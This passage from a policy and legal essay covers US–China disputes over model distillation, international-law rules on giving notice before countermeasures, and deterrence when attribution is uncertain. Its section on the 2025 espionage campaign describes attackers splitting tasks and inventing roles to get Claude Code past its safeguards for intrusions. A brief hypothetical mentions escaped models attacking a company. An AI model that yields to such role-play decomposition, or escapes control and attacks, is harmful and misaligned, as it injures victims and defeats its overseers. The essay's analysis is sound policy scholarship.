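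The accused developers could learn more from the post than anyone else. MiniMax learned that Anthropic had found its campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. It also learned that Anthropic had noticed MiniMax redirecting nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch, so next time it could switch more gradually.

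Anthropic said in a post that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and "relevant authorities". The post does not mention any approach to the Chinese government. The same month, OpenAI complained to Congress in a letter to members of the House committee on China, describing signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (Defense One, 2026). DeepSeek had earlier said that it trained its V3 model on material from the web and had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI. This does not rule out unintentional use, because the web already contains many answers written by OpenAI's models.

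### A public memorandum, then a demarche

PBS (2026) reported that on 23 April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. In a memorandum, he said the government had information about these campaigns, but he named no companies. He promised that the government would share what it knew with American developers, help them coordinate their defences and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, called these steps reasonable but doubted they would stop the distillation. They reminded him of the ineffective American responses to 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft.

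The next day the State Department sent a cable telling its diplomats around the world to raise the matter with their host governments. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to a Reuters report published by Dawn, *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). The cable also said that a "separate demarche request and message" had gone to Beijing for diplomats to raise with China. The report doesn't give the demarche's contents, so it is unclear whether China received any evidence beyond what Anthropic had already published.

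Washington had handled commercial hacking in the opposite order, complaining privately in 2012 and bringing criminal charges two years later. By the time of this demarche, the three developers had known for two months that Anthropic had caught them, so the message put few secrets at risk. Even if the government had its own intelligence, it could base a protest on Anthropic's post. But Beijing could no longer restrain the companies quietly, because any action would now look like a concession to an American campaign.

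The cable's stated purpose was to warn other countries about the risks of using models distilled from American ones and to prepare for possible further action. This gave Beijing more reason for suspicion, since it could easily read the cable as an attempt to hurt sales of its AI products. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations groundless and described them as "deliberate attacks on China's development and progress in the AI industry". Trump still visited Beijing the following month.

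### What Chinese officials said in private

China gave its most encouraging answer in a private meeting in Chengdu in July, where US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but were open to acting where the conduct was intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments. This account of their answer comes from one American official, and China's internet regulator did not respond to Reuters' questions.

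The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading an inquiry into whether Chinese models used stolen American intellectual property, which could lead to sanctions, according to OECD's *US Investigates Chinese AI Models for Potential IP Theft, Considers Sanctions*. China's public answer was much less accommodating. The Commerce Ministry said in a statement on 27 July that the accusations had no factual or legal basis, according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry pointed out that Chinese and American companies had been releasing their leading models at nearly the same time, which it took as evidence against simple copying.

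The difference between the two answers is some evidence for raising complaints privately. In Chengdu, the Chinese officials could accept a principle without admitting that any Chinese company had broken it. The offer is vague, since Beijing would presumably decide what counted as theft. Still, the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking also depended on finding a kind of conduct that both governments could condemn.

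### The September advisory

On 8 September three US agencies published the most detailed accusation so far. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three developers that Anthropic had accused in February. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign against Claude. The advisory listed the American models that each company had used and often the skills it had tried to copy. The agencies said the six had together extracted "billions of tokens", the fragments of text that language models process. They addressed their advice to American companies but published it openly, so the six could read it too.

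The advisory says that the companies acted "[l]ikely with Chinese government awareness". As The Next Web points out, this is a hedged claim that the government knew, not that it directed the companies. The claim is also modest because Beijing openly encourages distillation to make AI cheaper. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed do not instruct companies to distil American models.

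Some of the advisory's dates conflict with the models' release dates. It says that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its own R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, while R1 had come out early that year. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of V3 and gave the wrong period. The mistake doesn't discredit the rest of the advisory, but including more detail in an accusation gives the accused more to dispute.

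The claim that distillation is "the core" of these companies' work is also hard to check. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A few months earlier, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* had supported sanctions but acknowledged that the public record did not show how much any particular developer depended on distillation. An American official told Reuters distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying engineering, algorithms, data and model design had mattered too.

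Some of the evidence for distillation is public, so Washington could show it to Beijing without revealing secrets. Reuters found it in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training data for smaller models in the company's Qwen family. An earlier Reuters review, carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had also trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These papers don't show who used fraudulent accounts, but they make distillation itself hard to deny.

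A Chinese company might still suspect that some of the advisory came from spying. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, had recently said that Chinese AI companies were legitimate targets for American espionage. Three days after the advisory, China's Commerce Ministry condemned his remarks and accused Washington of double standards, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). China Daily's *China firmly against US espionage activities* (2026) reported that the ministry also threatened to use China's Counter-Espionage Law. Ellis did not say that the CIA would pass secrets to American companies, but his remarks make it harder to explain in Beijing the distinction behind the 2015 agreement between spying for national security and stealing for companies.

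### China's case

China answered the advisory within a day. Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry said she had not read the specific reports and hoped the United States would refrain from unfounded accusations, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that AI companies everywhere use, including American ones, according to People's Daily Online's *中国AI企業による米国AIモデル「蒸留」に関する米側のサイバーセキュリティ勧告に商務部がコメント* (2026). The ministry also said that American companies had distilled Chinese models on a large scale and that Washington was using state power to suppress competition.

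Much of this is fair. Distillation isn't illegal, and both Anthropic and the three agencies describe it as a legitimate technique. The United States also restricts China's access to chips, and Anthropic explicitly connected the two issues. An analysis published by Fudan University attributes the American campaign to unease about China's progress, especially with open models. Some American businesses also have an interest in China's side of the argument. Global Times reported that nearly 200 US startups have asked Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

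But the ministry was mostly defending the technique, while the Americans were objecting to how the companies obtained the outputs. A company that distils an open Chinese model is using something its developer chose to release, whereas Anthropic accuses the Chinese developers of opening fraudulent accounts to get round a ban on access from China. Even that is a breach of a company's terms of use, which companies and courts usually handle. Lichtenberg (2026) described Anthropic's accusations as part of an older debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. A government that wants China's help would probably do better to complain about the fraudulent accounts than about distillation.

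Stolen weights would leave less room for this disagreement. Nobody calls it standard practice to break into a competitor's servers and copy its model, and the officials in Chengdu said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. But none of the 2025 and 2026 accusations described here concerns a state that copied a frontier model's weights, so they aren't evidence of how Beijing would respond to such an accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the nearest case, the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. That case involved an insider and companies, so American prosecutors could pursue it without asking China to seize a stolen model.

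### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the espionage case, a suspected state group used an American model without stealing it. In mid-September 2025 the group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into trying to break into about 30 organisations around the world, and some of the intrusions succeeded. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies (The Hacker News, 2025).

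The operators divided the attack into small tasks and invented roles for themselves to get past Claude's safeguards. AI agents then searched for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords, moved through the victims' networks and copied data, according to MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking techniques. People still directed the campaign but left most of the work to the agents.

Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) on 13 November, about two months after the attacks. It attributed them to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. MITRE more cautiously describes a "likely China nexus espionage actor", which could have links to China without working for its government. Showing that a group works for a government is the hardest step of attribution.

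Before publishing its findings, Anthropic had banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations. It had also shared the findings with government agencies and industry partners, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. That list does not include the Chinese government. Anthropic had little need for Beijing's help with containment, because it could cut off the accounts itself and the victims could secure their own networks. If a model's weights were stolen, neither step would stop the thief from running it.

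Some security researchers criticised the report because, unlike Mandiant's report on APT1, it contained no technical indicators. Without them, other organisations couldn't check whether the same group had broken into their networks, and outside experts couldn't test the attribution.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the indicators. Unpublished indicators can remain useful for tracking a group, as they did with APT1. Also, much of the best evidence in an AI-run attack is in the AI company's records of what the attackers asked the model to do, and publishing those instructions could teach other attackers how to get around the safeguards. But Anthropic could have let a few independent researchers examine the evidence in confidence, which is close to what Carnegie and Carson propose for governments.

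### When the company decides before the government

Even if the American government wants to keep quiet about an AI-run attack, a company may already have alerted the attackers by closing their accounts. A pattern of closures can reveal how much the company knows, though not who it thinks was using the accounts. Suppose a Chinese developer uses 200 fraudulent accounts and normally loses about four a week. It learns almost nothing if four more are closed. But if 150 are closed in one night, it can infer that the company has found something they have in common, and can work out what that was by comparing them with the 50 still open.

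Bans may do little to stop a large operation. Anthropic says that when it bans one account in a reseller's network, another takes its place, and the September advisory describes systems that switch automatically to a new route when a company blocks the old one. The resellers therefore learn from the bans while the distillation continues. Anthropic gained an unusually complete view of MiniMax's methods by watching quietly, but a developer being watched keeps collecting answers in the meantime.

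The advisory recommends subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, which gives them no obvious warning. This might spoil their training data without revealing which accounts the company has found. The Next Web objects that if a company suspected the wrong account, ordinary customers would get worse answers with no way of knowing it. By publishing the advice, the agencies also alerted distillers to look out for altered answers, though the advisory says some were already checking for such defences.

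A company that bans an attacker's accounts can unknowingly disrupt intelligence gathering. If an American agency were secretly monitoring the group behind the attack, a sudden ban might lead the group to change its methods and end the agency's access. The military's rules on intelligence gain and loss don't bind private companies, and the agency may be reluctant to explain why it wants a delay. Anthropic shared its findings on the espionage campaign with government agencies, but public reports don't show whether it did so before banning the accounts.

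American companies may find it easier to publish a warning than to exchange details privately with each other. Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that the companies shared little information about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. The memorandum includes a promise to help them coordinate, but clearer legal guidance would probably help more.

Company reports on misuse are also becoming too numerous for diplomats to follow up one by one. Malpedia's catalogue entry for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) also lists a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse, with more than 30 of the company's labels for groups or campaigns. A government would have to choose which of these cases to raise with another state, and a suspected state might read meaning into the choice.

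### What the accusations have changed so far

The accusations have not visibly stopped the distillation. Moonshot was among the developers that Anthropic accused in February, and it apparently continued afterward. The September advisory says that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5, a later model, to train its Kimi K3 model. The advisory also says that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

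It is harder to tell whether the total rose or fell, because Anthropic counted exchanges with its own models, while the advisory gives a rough number of tokens for several companies' models over almost two years. The list of accused developers doubled between February and September, but this could reflect better detection or a greater willingness to name them. Some developers may also have cut back without anyone outside the companies noticing.

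The accusations also did not break off the talks, whereas the 2014 indictment had ended those of the cybersecurity working group. In September 2026 the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, but in the same statement it offered "constructive" and professional discussions through the planned AI dialogue. Later that month the two governments agreed to set up the channel for AI incidents. Beijing may have found it easier to keep talking because Washington had accused companies and said only that the Chinese government probably knew.

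China has also had little reason to expect serious penalties for distillation. A bill that a House committee advanced in April would require the US government to identify those responsible within 180 days of becoming law, publish a list of them and consider trade restrictions, and would allow sanctions. On 16 November Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips, but Reuters did not report that they were a punishment for distillation. It is too early to conclude that pressure over distillation would fail, because the earlier complaints about commercial hacking also had little visible effect before the indictment and the threat of sanctions.

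## Does international law require notice to the suspected state?

International law seldom requires a government to tell a suspected state anything. A victim state must normally notify the suspect before retaliating in a way that would otherwise be illegal, although states disagree about the exceptions. The victim doesn't have to publish its evidence. It probably has no duty to warn the suspect of a danger to both countries either, unless the danger comes from the victim's own territory.

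### What a victim must say before it retaliates

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that international law permits in response to another state's unlawful act. In the 1970s, for example, France refused to let an American airline change to a different size of aircraft in London. The United States then ordered a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles, and a tribunal found this response proportionate. Countermeasures are supposed to make the other state stop its unlawful act and repair the damage, not to punish it.

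The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility drafted by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles aren't a treaty, but governments and courts use them as the main guide to customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it as law. Two of them deal with notice, in the final text of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001):

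- Under article 43, a state that holds another responsible must give it notice of the claim. It may also say what the other state should do to stop and what form reparation should take.
- Under article 52, it must call on the other state to stop and make reparation before it takes countermeasures.
- Article 52 also requires it to announce any decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate.
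- It may still take "urgent countermeasures" that are necessary to preserve its rights.

As written, the urgency exception removes only the duty to announce countermeasures and offer talks, so the victim state must still call on the other state to stop.

The International Law Commission explained that because countermeasures can have serious consequences, the other state should first hear the claim and have some chance to respond. The wait may be short, and the victim can send both notices at once. The commission's example of an urgent case is a state that withdraws its money from the victim's banks before the victim can freeze it. B could move stolen model weights at least as quickly, so A would have a good argument for acting without announcing its plans.

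The call to stop need not reveal much. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, writes that it needs no special form and that even a very general condemnation might be enough. A could write that B is responsible for stealing a model and must delete the copy, without mentioning dates, servers or the unit involved. But A's general draft in the invented case, which only asked for help, would probably not count because it doesn't hold B responsible. The law therefore requires A to accuse B, which a government hoping for cooperation would most like to avoid.

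### Where governments disagree

CCDCOE's *National position of the United Kingdom (2018)* quotes a speech by Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general. He accepted most of the International Law Commission's rules on countermeasures but said that Britain did not always have to give notice before using them against a covert cyber intrusion. He argued that the law could not require a country to expose "highly sensitive capabilities" used in its defence. A British statement in 2021 added that a country does not always have to call on the responsible state to stop before taking countermeasures.

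Other governments have since taken positions of their own. The table is based on the statements in CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*.

| State | Year | When the victim may skip notice | May it also skip the call to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 2020 | When the other side could thwart the response | Not stated |
| Norway | 2021 | When notice might reveal sensitive methods or capabilities, or keep the response from working | Not stated |
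| United Kingdom | 2021 | When notice could expose sensitive capabilities and spoil the response | Yes |
| United States | 2021 | When the victim must act urgently to preserve its rights | Yes |
| Costa Rica | 2023 | When notice would defeat the purpose of the response | Yes |
| Czech Republic | 2024 | When the matter is urgent | No |
| Austria | 2024 | When the matter is urgent | Not stated |

Most of these governments rely on urgency, which the 2001 articles already allow. Britain and Norway would also let a victim withhold notice to protect a secret. The British exception mainly protects the tools a victim would use to respond. Norway's mention of "methods" could also cover how the victim detected the intrusion, so it fits A's problem with the intercept better.

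The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), an influential guide by independent experts, also treats notice as a rule with exceptions. More states are still publishing official positions on the law of cyber operations. By early 2026, 17 of NATO's 32 members had done so, with Slovenia among the latest, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*.

These are mostly the views of Western governments and their partners. In 2017 China urged states not to introduce countermeasures into cyberspace, so it might reject an American countermeasure even if Washington had given careful notice. Brazil said in 2021 that states needed to discuss further whether countermeasures were legal. It worried that hackers could disguise their work and lead a victim to punish an innocent country.

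Dias concludes that the call to stop is still required, despite several governments' objections. States have nearly always made such a call before acting, even in urgent cases, and a few recent statements aren't enough to change the law. She finds the duty to announce countermeasures much less settled, because governments including Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States opposed a strict version while the commission was drafting it.

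### Does secrecy defeat the purpose of notice?

Suppose A has secret access to a server in B that holds the stolen weights, and plans to delete them. If A announces the plan, B can unplug the server, move the copy and look for A's way in. Notice is supposed to give B a chance to comply, but here it would mainly help B prevent the deletion, so the British argument is strong in this case.

It works less well against the call to stop, because A can demand that B delete the copy without mentioning its own access to the server. Dias suggests that in urgent cases a victim could make the demand and act immediately afterwards. This would protect A's access, but B would have no real chance to comply before A acted. Model weights are easy to move, so any delay long enough for B to delete the copy would also give B time to hide it.

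The objection to acting without notice is that B may be innocent. On 20 March in the invented case, A is only 77 per cent sure that B's government is responsible. If B is innocent and receives the demand, it can deny responsibility and perhaps find the copy. If A deletes files in B without asking and is wrong about B, A will itself have broken international law. The International Law Commission says that a state taking countermeasures acts "at its own risk", and an honest mistake does not excuse the breach.

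Wright partly answered this by insisting that the victim must be confident about who was responsible. Once A has the intercept and is about 99 per cent sure, a warning is much less likely to correct a mistake. The case for silence is therefore strongest when attribution is nearly certain, and that certainty may come from the source A wants to protect.

The British exception could also leave the notice rule with little effect. Most offensive cyber tools depend on secrecy, since a target that learns about a weakness can fix it, so a government could claim the exception almost every time it used one. Britain says that the decision to skip notice must be necessary and proportionate, but the victim state would make that judgment itself. The exception would be easier to defend if it applied only when the response depended on a secret tool. The British statement of 2021 seems to cover any countermeasure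 against a covert intrusion, even one that reveals no such tool, such as stopping an airline's flights.

Under a sensible compromise that Dias proposes, a victim could skip advance notice when it would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure, provided the two states could still settle the dispute peacefully. State A would delete the files, then tell State B what it had done and offer to talk. A would give up some secrecy, but the countermeasure is unlikely to persuade B to do anything if B never connects it with the theft.

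Even if A gave notice, lawyers could disagree about whether deleting the files was a countermeasure. The articles allow countermeasures only to "induce" the other state to comply, and A would be acting itself instead of getting the other state to act. Dias thinks the word is broad enough to include such direct action.

### Sanctions usually need no notice

Governments can avoid these problems by responding with retorsion, the legal term for acts that are unfriendly but lawful. Braverman, then Britain's attorney general, mentioned economic sanctions, travel restrictions and exclusion from international groups in her 2022 speech *International Law in Future Frontiers*. A state can use such measures whether or not the other side has broken the law.

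The rules on countermeasures don't apply to retorsion, so A could restrict exports of computer chips to B without warning, provided it had not promised B otherwise in a treaty. A sanction that broke a trade agreement would need a legal justification, possibly as a countermeasure. Norway recommends retorsion when a victim is unsure who attacked it, because a mistake would not make the victim's response unlawful.

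Obama's threat of sanctions against China in 2015 therefore didn't depend on proving a breach of international law. Governments often announce such threats anyway, since a threat can't influence a state that doesn't know about it.

### Is it unlawful to steal model weights?

A state can take countermeasures only against a state that has broken international law, and spying may not be a breach. States have long spied on one another, and international law has no general ban on it. Lawyers therefore ask whether a particular spying operation broke some other rule.

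Stealing weights might break the ban on intervention in another state's affairs. Braverman said that intervention must be coercive, which separates it from "routine and legitimate information-gathering". A thief who quietly copies a file doesn't force the victim's government to do anything, so on this view the theft would normally be lawful between states, even if it was a crime in A.

Sovereignty is another candidate. ComplexDiscovery reports that most NATO members treat it as a rule that a cyber operation can break, while Britain treats it as a general principle. The difference may not matter much for theft, because copying the weights leaves the original intact. Most of these governments would probably find a breach if an operation caused substantial harm, such as physical damage or injury, but not if its effects were negligible. A could reply that losing control of a dangerous model is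 a substantial harm, but to agree, other governments would have to count what might happen later as an effect of the break-in.

A would also have to be careful about arguing that an intrusion into a foreign network is unlawful whenever it takes something valuable. By that standard, A's own intelligence service has probably broken the law many times, perhaps even to obtain the intercept. The United States avoided this problem in 2015 by asking China for a political promise that covered only theft for commercial gain.

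The legal position changes if B uses the stolen model to attack. Braverman's examples of operations that could be unlawful include making hospital computers fail and cutting off power to homes. A country attacked in this way would have a much better claim to countermeasures than a laboratory's home government has after a theft, but it might not know enough in time. The US Defense Department's general counsel said in 2020 that victims often can't establish quickly that an act was unlawful and that a state was behind it, and that countermeasures would not be available in those cases.

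For theft alone, the rules on notice may matter less than the British argument implies. If the theft was lawful, A can't take countermeasures, so it has no reason to give the prior notice they require. It can still impose sanctions, which don't require notice.

### Must the accuser show its evidence?

Governments agree more about disclosure than about notice. Wright said that no rule obliges a state to disclose the information behind an attribution or to make the attribution public. Britain sometimes publishes its conclusion and sometimes gives it "only to the country concerned". According to ComplexDiscovery, the NATO allies' published positions support the view that a state need not disclose its evidence. Israel leaves the choice of whether to disclose entirely to the victim state.

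Norway, which asks for the most, says the victim should normally tell the accused state its grounds for attribution, but doesn't require technical details that might reveal "sensitive methods of interception and detection". In the invented case, A could mention the laboratory's logs and leave out the intercept.

The United Nations norms are voluntary, and they don't require an accuser to give its evidence to the accused state. In 2015 a UN group of government experts recommended that states consider all relevant information after an incident, including its context and the difficulty of attribution. The group also said that accusations against states should be substantiated, and that an attack's origin in a country's territory might not be enough to blame its government. American officials needed the same caution in 1998, when they suspected Iraq.

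A victim state can keep its evidence secret, but it still needs to have evidence. Canada asks for "reasonable grounds", and Finland for convincing evidence of who was responsible. If the case reached an international court, A would have to prove that B was responsible. CCDCOE notes that such courts have often asked for "clear and convincing evidence". A could then have to choose between revealing the intercept and losing the case. Few disputes over hacking are likely to reach an international court, because these courts generally need both states' consent to hear a case.

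### Must a government warn of a shared danger?

The leading case about warnings arose in 1946, when two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and dozens of sailors died. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned approaching ships. The court did not establish who had laid the mines. Because Albania controlled the area and Britain could not easily investigate there, the court allowed Britain to prove Albania's knowledge by inference.

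The judgment relied partly on a wider principle, quoted in CCDCOE's *Scenario 06*, that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. This puts the duty on the state where the danger starts. If OpenAI's escaped models had broken into a Chinese company, and the US government had known that they were still attacking it, China would have had a fairly good argument that the US should warn it or stop the models. But if stolen weights are on servers in B, A doesn't control those servers, so the judgment gives A no clear duty to warn B, even if criminals could use the weights against B's hospitals.

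A warning from A could, however, create a duty for B. Until it arrives, an innocent B can truthfully say that it knew nothing about the servers. Once warned, B may itself be breaking the law if it does nothing while criminals use them to attack hospitals in A. This gives A a legal reason to send even a neutral notice. The notice would need to identify the servers well enough for B to act, so A might have to share some of the addresses from its technical draft.

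ComplexDiscovery reports that most NATO allies consider the duty binding in cyberspace, but Britain and the United States say it is not yet binding. Israel also treats it as voluntary. If the United States accused China of breaking this duty, it would have to explain why the duty binds China but not the United States.

Under the voluntary norms of 2015, states should also respond to requests for assistance (Pawlak 2026, *A UN Effect?*). This norm concerns attacks on critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power grids, so a private AI laboratory might not qualify. It applies to the state that receives the request, so a victim that says nothing doesn't violate it. A state that refuses to help faces no legal penalty, as Estonia found when Russia refused its request in 2007.

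## When does telling the suspect deter, and when is silence better?

Since the law mostly leaves the decision to the victim, A has to judge whether telling B would do more good than harm. Besides helping to find the stolen copy, a warning might deter B from stealing again by making it expect consequences. Whether it does depends mostly on what A does afterwards.

### How being caught can deter

Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, propose that a state that blame could hurt should not attack if the chance that its victim can expose it is greater than the gain from the attack divided by the loss from being blamed. If B values a stolen model at 20 and expects to lose 50 from sanctions, it should hold back once it puts the chance of punishment above 40 per cent. A warning can raise B's estimate of that chance by showing that A noticed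 the theft.

B's leaders also lose deniability once they are caught. They could dismiss one theft as the work of an ambitious officer, but they could hardly say that about a second theft after A had told them about the first.

A warning with no consequences can weaken deterrence. Suppose B initially thinks that A has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a theft, and that A's government is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to punish one. A willing government that noticed would act within six months 80 per cent of the time, and an unwilling one never would. Suppose too that a warning would convince B that A has a 90 per cent chance of noticing the next theft. The table uses these invented figures to show what B should believe after six months.

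| What A did | Chance that A is willing to punish | Chance that A notices the next theft | Chance of punishment next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said nothing | 38% | 50% | 15% |
| Warned B, then did nothing | 17% | 90% | 12% |
| Warned B, then imposed sanctions | 100% | 90% | 72% |

B originally put the chance of punishment at 20 per cent. If A says nothing, that falls only to 15 per cent, because B can't tell whether A chose to do nothing or never noticed. If A warns B but imposes no sanctions, B no longer has this doubt, and its estimate falls below 15 per cent even though it now knows that A is good at noticing. Only a warning followed by sanctions raises the estimate above 40 per cent, the level at which B would hold back. In 2016 Washington repeatedly warned Moscow but imposed no sanctions until after the election.

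### When there are several suspects

A also has to think about states other than B. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do, to study one defender with several possible attackers. In their model, one attacker at a time may get a chance to strike. The defender then decides whom to punish, if anyone, using evidence that may point to the wrong attacker, miss a real attack or suggest an attack that never happened.

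Each attacker strikes if its gain outweighs the added risk of punishment. The defender punishes a suspect if the benefit of punishing is greater than the chance that the suspect is innocent multiplied by the extra loss the defender would suffer from a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, the benefit is a quarter of that loss, so the defender has to be more than 75 per cent sure of the suspect's guilt. After the server match, the defender would be 77 per cent sure of A's guilt, which is just enough to punish A.

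When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack at lower risk even if the attackers never communicate. Baliga and colleagues give the example of the 2018 Olympics attack, in which Russian military intelligence hid behind North Korea's reputation for hacking. Wolitzky told MIT News that a habit of retaliating against Russia and China after every cyberattack "gives North Korea and Iran impunity". If A routinely blames B for stolen models, a third state can steal them with little fear. The third state also has good reason to use B's servers, since the model predicts that attackers will most often imitate a state that is aggressive and easy to identify.

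Better evidence usually strengthens deterrence in the model, for example when the defender has fewer false alarms or detects more attacks for which it can also identify the attacker. But detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the defender cannot reliably tell who is responsible. In an invented example, Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but many of the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran becomes too unsure to punish either country, so both attack at every opportunity, up from 80 per cent of opportunities for Israel and 50 per cent for Saudi Arabia.

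A defender can also lose by seeking too much certainty. In another example, the United States punishes some apparent attacks from North Korean servers, although they might be false alarms. American officials then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, which they can sometimes find after a real attack. When they don't find the code, they now think a false alarm is more likely and hesitate to punish. North Korea can exploit this hesitation, and the chance that it attacks rises from 25 to 33 per cent.

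The last result gives A some reason to leave an intercept out of its warning, even if B could never stop the intercepted conversations. Baliga and colleagues note that better evidence can weaken deterrence only if the attackers know about it, at least roughly. Once B knows that A sometimes hears its officers' conversations, it can guess that A will hesitate when it has only a server match.

In the model, a defender that gains a more damaging way to retaliate always deters better, but one that gains a less damaging way may deter worse, because officials who are unsure of the culprit will be tempted to use it instead. The paper is about weapons, but a diplomatic protest could have the same effect if A's officials sent one whenever they could not agree on sanctions. However, a protest to an innocent B might still lead to the recovery of the copy, a kind of benefit the model leaves out.

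A defender does better if it can commit in advance to how it will respond to an attack. After an attack, officials weigh the benefit of punishing the culprit against the risk of a mistake, and it is too late to deter that attack. If they commit beforehand, they can take deterrence into account. In the model, the best commitment reduces attacks by everyone, but it doesn't always mean harsher punishment. When the evidence is especially ambiguous, the defender may do better to punish less than it would without a commitment.

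*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), an earlier article by the same three scholars, describes a hypothetical theft of fighter jet plans from an American contractor. The intrusion seems to come from China, but others could have faked that. The article recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't. A could follow this advice by announcing that it will impose sanctions for any theft of frontier weights that it attributes with high confidence, and by asking for help when its evidence is weaker.

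A defender in this model can punish or do nothing, but can't send a message. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, let a defender signal how strongly it could retaliate. They find that signalling can deter an attacker, and that the defender can sometimes gain by sending imprecise signals. This mildly supports a vague warning, although their signals concern the defender's power to retaliate, and a theft notice mostly concerns what the victim knows.

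### Would an accusation hurt B?

A could be almost certain that B is guilty and still gain nothing by blaming it. Edwards and colleagues call an attacker vulnerable if blame can hurt it. A victim that blames an attacker that isn't vulnerable only makes itself look weak. They use this to explain why, after Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. Syria probably knew who had done it but had no good way to respond.

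A victim that can't tell whether its attacker is vulnerable should assign blame only if the chance that it is vulnerable exceeds

(C − n) / (g + C),

where g is the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, C is the cost of blaming one that isn't vulnerable, and n is the cost of doing nothing. With invented values of 20, 30 and 5, the victim should be more than 50 per cent sure. If public anger raised the cost of doing nothing from 5 to 15, the threshold would fall to 30 per cent. The paper explains the American decision to blame Russia publicly in October 2016 in this way, noting that Obama himself doubted that shaming Moscow would work.

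The victim can do little to deter an attacker that isn't vulnerable to blame. It can deter a vulnerable one by reducing what the attacker gains or increasing what the attacker loses, but Edwards and colleagues find that the victim rarely benefits from getting better at attributing attacks. That seems too pessimistic if the suspect doubts that the victim can trace anything at all, because their rule for how the attacker acts depends on its fear of exposure.

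The hard part is knowing whether B is vulnerable. For example, the paper offers the decline in Chinese commercial hacking as a possible case of a state that exposure could hurt, but later suggests that China may not have been vulnerable over industrial espionage. Both could be true at different times, since China made its promise only when sanctions seemed close.

A state may also be vulnerable to blame for what others do on its territory. In 2008, after the group Islamic Jihad fired rockets from Gaza, Israel announced that it would hold Hamas, which governed Gaza, accountable for any attack from there. Edwards and colleagues wrote in 2017 that Hamas had usually restrained Islamic Jihad since then. A could similarly tell B that it expects B's government to stop anyone on its territory from using the stolen model. A would then not have to prove who ordered the theft, but B might find the message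 insulting if it is innocent.

### What A can afford to show

B may need to see some evidence before it takes the threat seriously. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) studies a similar problem with military capabilities that stop working once an opponent understands them. It suggests that a government deciding whether to reveal such a capability consider whether it has other ways of doing the same thing and how easily the opponent could respond.

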